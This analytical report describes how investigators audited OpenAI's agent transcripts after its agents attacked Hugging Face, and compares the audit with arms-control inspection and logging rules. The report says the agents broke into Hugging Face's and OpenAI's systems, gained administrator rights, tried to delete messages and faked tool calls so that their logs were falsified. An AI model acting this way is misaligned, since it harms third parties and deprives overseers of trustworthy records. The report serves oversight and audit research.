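| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. That was a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but the investigators couldn't tell how much they weren't seeing. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search, close to one the investigators had proposed, for every transcript from the test that mentioned the board. The investigators could state that rule in their report, so a reader can see what it would include and miss.

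### Estimating what was missing

On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and matched roughly a quarter of the messages about the attack to a transcript. The 285 transcripts therefore covered only a minority of the attack. The investigators noted this limitation in their draft, and OpenAI then offered them the fuller set. If they had published after the two days originally planned, they would have based their conclusions on perhaps a third of the relevant activity.

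Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with the full set. They found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of another six, but could not trace the last one. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages from missing agents could still be as high as about 5%. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so they estimate that they had slightly over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

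This test is a one-way version of comparing a harness's record with an outside ledger. It can reveal a missing transcript if the agent's messages survive. But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, and the test would have given the same result if someone had removed an agent from both.

But such a deletion would have been hard to hide. The agents answered one another by name, passed on tasks and shared files, so removing one without leaving traces would have required editing the transcripts of every agent that had dealt with it. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and OpenAI had about two weeks. The test is therefore good evidence that the transcripts weren't chosen carelessly or selectively, and some evidence that none were deliberately removed.

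The agents themselves could also have altered the board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, some agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw no attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

### Transcripts with false entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, the 7% mentioned earlier, contained faked tool calls. Keeping the transcripts out of the agents' reach prevented later edits, but the entries could still be false because the agents had interfered with what the recording software received.

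Wijk and colleagues kept the affected transcripts in their evidence and tried to determine the extent of the falsification. Their first search for deception had missed it. A search aimed at tampering found the 96 cases but missed some they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. Every falsified call they found was a small trial of the method and easy to spot, including one whose false output was a label marking it as a test.

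The agents' recorded reasoning also helped, because agents often wrote in it about what they were falsifying. A search found no attempts to doctor the reasoning itself. An agent that expects a grader to read only its actions has little reason to lie in its reasoning, so the reasoning is useful as an admission. This would stop working if agents came to expect someone to read their reasoning.

The investigators also looked for subtler or longer falsifications and found none. They argue that agents could hardly have gone from crude trials to perfect concealment without leaving some cases in between. This is reasonable, especially since the agents discussed their progress on the board. But the investigators had no time to search the board thoroughly for claims of success, and they don't rule out having missed something. Their main findings probably still hold, because hundreds of transcripts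 and messages describe the same events. A claim about what one agent did at one moment would be much less certain.

### An instrument supplied by the host

Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's model and one of the two that had carried out the attack.

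The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk as calling the model "very credulous". The investigators checked samples by hand, but they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

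A second model from another developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could have run a model with public weights on a machine inside the building. They could also have planted a few known events in the transcripts and counted how many the analysis found.

### What the investigators could not examine

In July, before the visits, METR had described the access that a proper investigation of such an incident would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which can be set beside what OpenAI allowed:

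| METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |

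OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test whether the model would behave the same way again. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

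The investigators had only OpenAI's word on several points. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and that nothing critical to the incident was missing from the period before that date. The investigators saw only one transcript from that period. OpenAI's statements are status reports, and an outsider can't check them. They still carry more weight than an agent's "Done", because a company that lied to investigators would risk exposure by any employee who knew.

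OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the visit. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't see what was removed, so they have to rely on the investigators' judgment of whether it matters.

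OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who needs the host's permission for her next visit faces this pressure even if she is honest.

### OpenAI's account, its critics and Hugging Face's records

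OpenAI (2026) first announced the visit as a "third-party assessment", then called it an independent investigation when the results came out. OpenAI states in its own technical report that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, also validated key findings. The report's account starts in May and includes some embarrassing admissions. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the agents' evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found evidence of an administrator-level break-in to the system that supplied the agents' software packages. OpenAI took that system offline but resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. It did not detect the activity that led it to the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. A company gains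 little by inventing failures like these, so they are among the more credible parts of its account. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see the report before publication and did not check it.

The Indian Express objects that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to a single week. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the criticism is largely fair. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The outside investigators summarise the instructions but don't reproduce them either.

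Hugging Face, the victim, had the only major record of the break-in that OpenAI did not hold. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, and later published an analysis of its systems that counted roughly 17,600 automated actions. Wijk and colleagues used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details, and it matched their transcripts on when the agents lost access.

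They could have filled the gap in their test of completeness by drawing a random sample of intrusions from Hugging Face's logs, instead of messages from the board, and looking for the agent behind each one. A deletion from both of OpenAI's records would then have shown up as an intrusion with no matching agent. This check would have worked only for actions that reached Hugging Face, and only if its logs had survived the attack intact.

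### What arms inspectors bring with them

Arms inspectors also depend on the party they inspect. They need a state's permission to enter, and its officials escort them and supply many of the documents they read. Over several decades, inspectors have developed ways to rely less on the state.

The most important thing inspectors can do is take their own measurements. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples at the site, which were harder for the state to falsify than its declaration, and laboratory analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times.

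Inspectors leave seals and cameras in place between visits. A traditional IAEA seal is a small metal cap that closes over a wire threaded through a container's fastening. Before issuing it, the agency records the unique pattern of marks inside the cap. An inspector later takes the seal back to headquarters, where staff compare the pattern with the record. The host can cut the wire at any time, but it can't replace the seal with an identical one. When North Korea broke the agency's seals and disabled its cameras in December 2002, the agency knew immediately that it could no longer vouch for the material.

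The cameras sit in housings designed to reveal tampering, and newer ones sign each image so that the agency can detect any alteration made in transit. The Sandia data-authentication work described earlier addressed the same problem. But signed images help only if inspectors receive them. In 2021 Iran began to withhold the recordings from some of the agency's cameras, and in 2022 it removed the cameras. The agency later reported that it could not reconstruct Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, during the gap.

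Inspectors also have to trust their instruments, which is difficult when the host insists on keeping them in its custody to protect its secrets. One solution from research on inspecting warheads is to build several identical instruments and let the inspector choose among them at random. With ten instruments, for example, she could use one and take the other nine home to dismantle. If her examination is good enough to reveal tampering, a host that rigged one instrument would escape detection only if she used that one, a 1 in 10 chance, and a host that rigged two would always be caught.

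Short notice limits how much a host can hide before a visit. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, but inspectors already on a site can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. The host may still cover sensitive equipment, so the rules must also require it to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

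### Counterparts in proposals for AI agreements

Researchers studying how states could verify an agreement on AI have adapted several of these measures. The table lists them alongside what happened at OpenAI.

| Arms-control practice | Counterpart for AI | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Seals | Snapshots of a model's weights that the chip itself stores | No outside seal on the transcripts reported |
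| Inspectors' own cameras | Monitoring devices attached to the chips | OpenAI's software made the recordings |
| Signed data | Attestation signed by the chip | OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted |
| Equipment tests | Examination of sample chips and monitoring devices | Spot checks on the analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Short-notice visits | Inspections of data centres | Visits on agreed dates, by invitation |

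*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, because a developer could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips that no inspector knew about.

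Once the chip has saved a snapshot of part of a run, the developer can't change its account of that run without detection. The scheme also depends on training records that are hard to forge, which proof-of-learning failed to provide. It also needs chips that their owners can't alter, and the physical attacks of 2025 make it doubtful that such chips exist.

Partly for such reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that had defeated the chips' security features would still have to defeat the separate devices and prevent its engineers from talking. The report cautions that much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been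 seriously tested.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need the suspected state's consent, such as inspections of data centres and developers, from those that don't, such as satellite images and customs data. For an auditor of a single company, the closest equivalents to satellite images are records held by the company's customers, suppliers and victims, such as Hugging Face's logs.

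Some of these measures would be fairly easy to copy without a treaty. A developer could anchor each day's agent transcripts with an outside body. Doing so would have raised the evidence at OpenAI from grade 1 to grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's four-level scale. It would not have exposed the false entries, because the agents falsified those before the software recorded them.

### What logging rules require

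Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Other articles require the company that provides the system to keep the logs and to give authorities access on request. After a postponement in 2026, these duties begin in December 2027 for most high-risk systems and in August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

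Article 12 requires the system itself to write the log, but it doesn't require a second writer, an outside seal or any other protection against tampering by the party that keeps it. A company could therefore comply fully while keeping a log it was able to rewrite, although rewriting it to mislead an authority would be unlawful. The threat of a penalty makes the log somewhat more credible, but only where a regulator has another way to discover the change. Article 12 would probably not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts research and testing that takes place before a system goes on the market.

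The Internet Engineering Task Force draft is more specific about content, listing seven minimum fields for agents' audit records, but the list doesn't determine who writes those records. An authorization server run by another organisation or the agent's own platform could write one, and the two records would look alike. A regulator who adopted the list could fix this by adding fields that identify the writer and whoever controls its signing key. The document is still a draft, so nobody has to follow it.

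### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Such evaluators could avoid some of the difficulties of a six-day visit. They could watch training as it happened, learn in advance which records exist, and notice when a file changed.

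METR and Redwood had already tried a version of this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, separately from the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers and supplied their computers, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, whereas the Hugging Face report included the investigators' statement about what was missing.

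Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that standards for access and reporting remain unsettled. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a nonprofit that takes no money from its host, though it may still do careful work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

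On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, published the most detailed of the reported terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only after establishing it independently or obtaining a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. Financial auditors similarly treat a client's refusal to let them write to its bank as part of the evidence.

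thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It points out that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce will see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, and METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. Those limits matter most for completeness. An evaluator who can't browse freely may be able to verify every file she receives without learning that another one exists.

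Most of these terms specify who may read OpenAI's records and what those readers may publish, but not who writes the records. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, may be an exception because it plans to monitor training runs with its own software. That would be closer to an inspector's camera than anything the investigators had in July. But Mother Jones finds Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. The readings will be much more useful to an outsider if Goodfire keeps them itself and OpenAI can't change the software or the data it receives.
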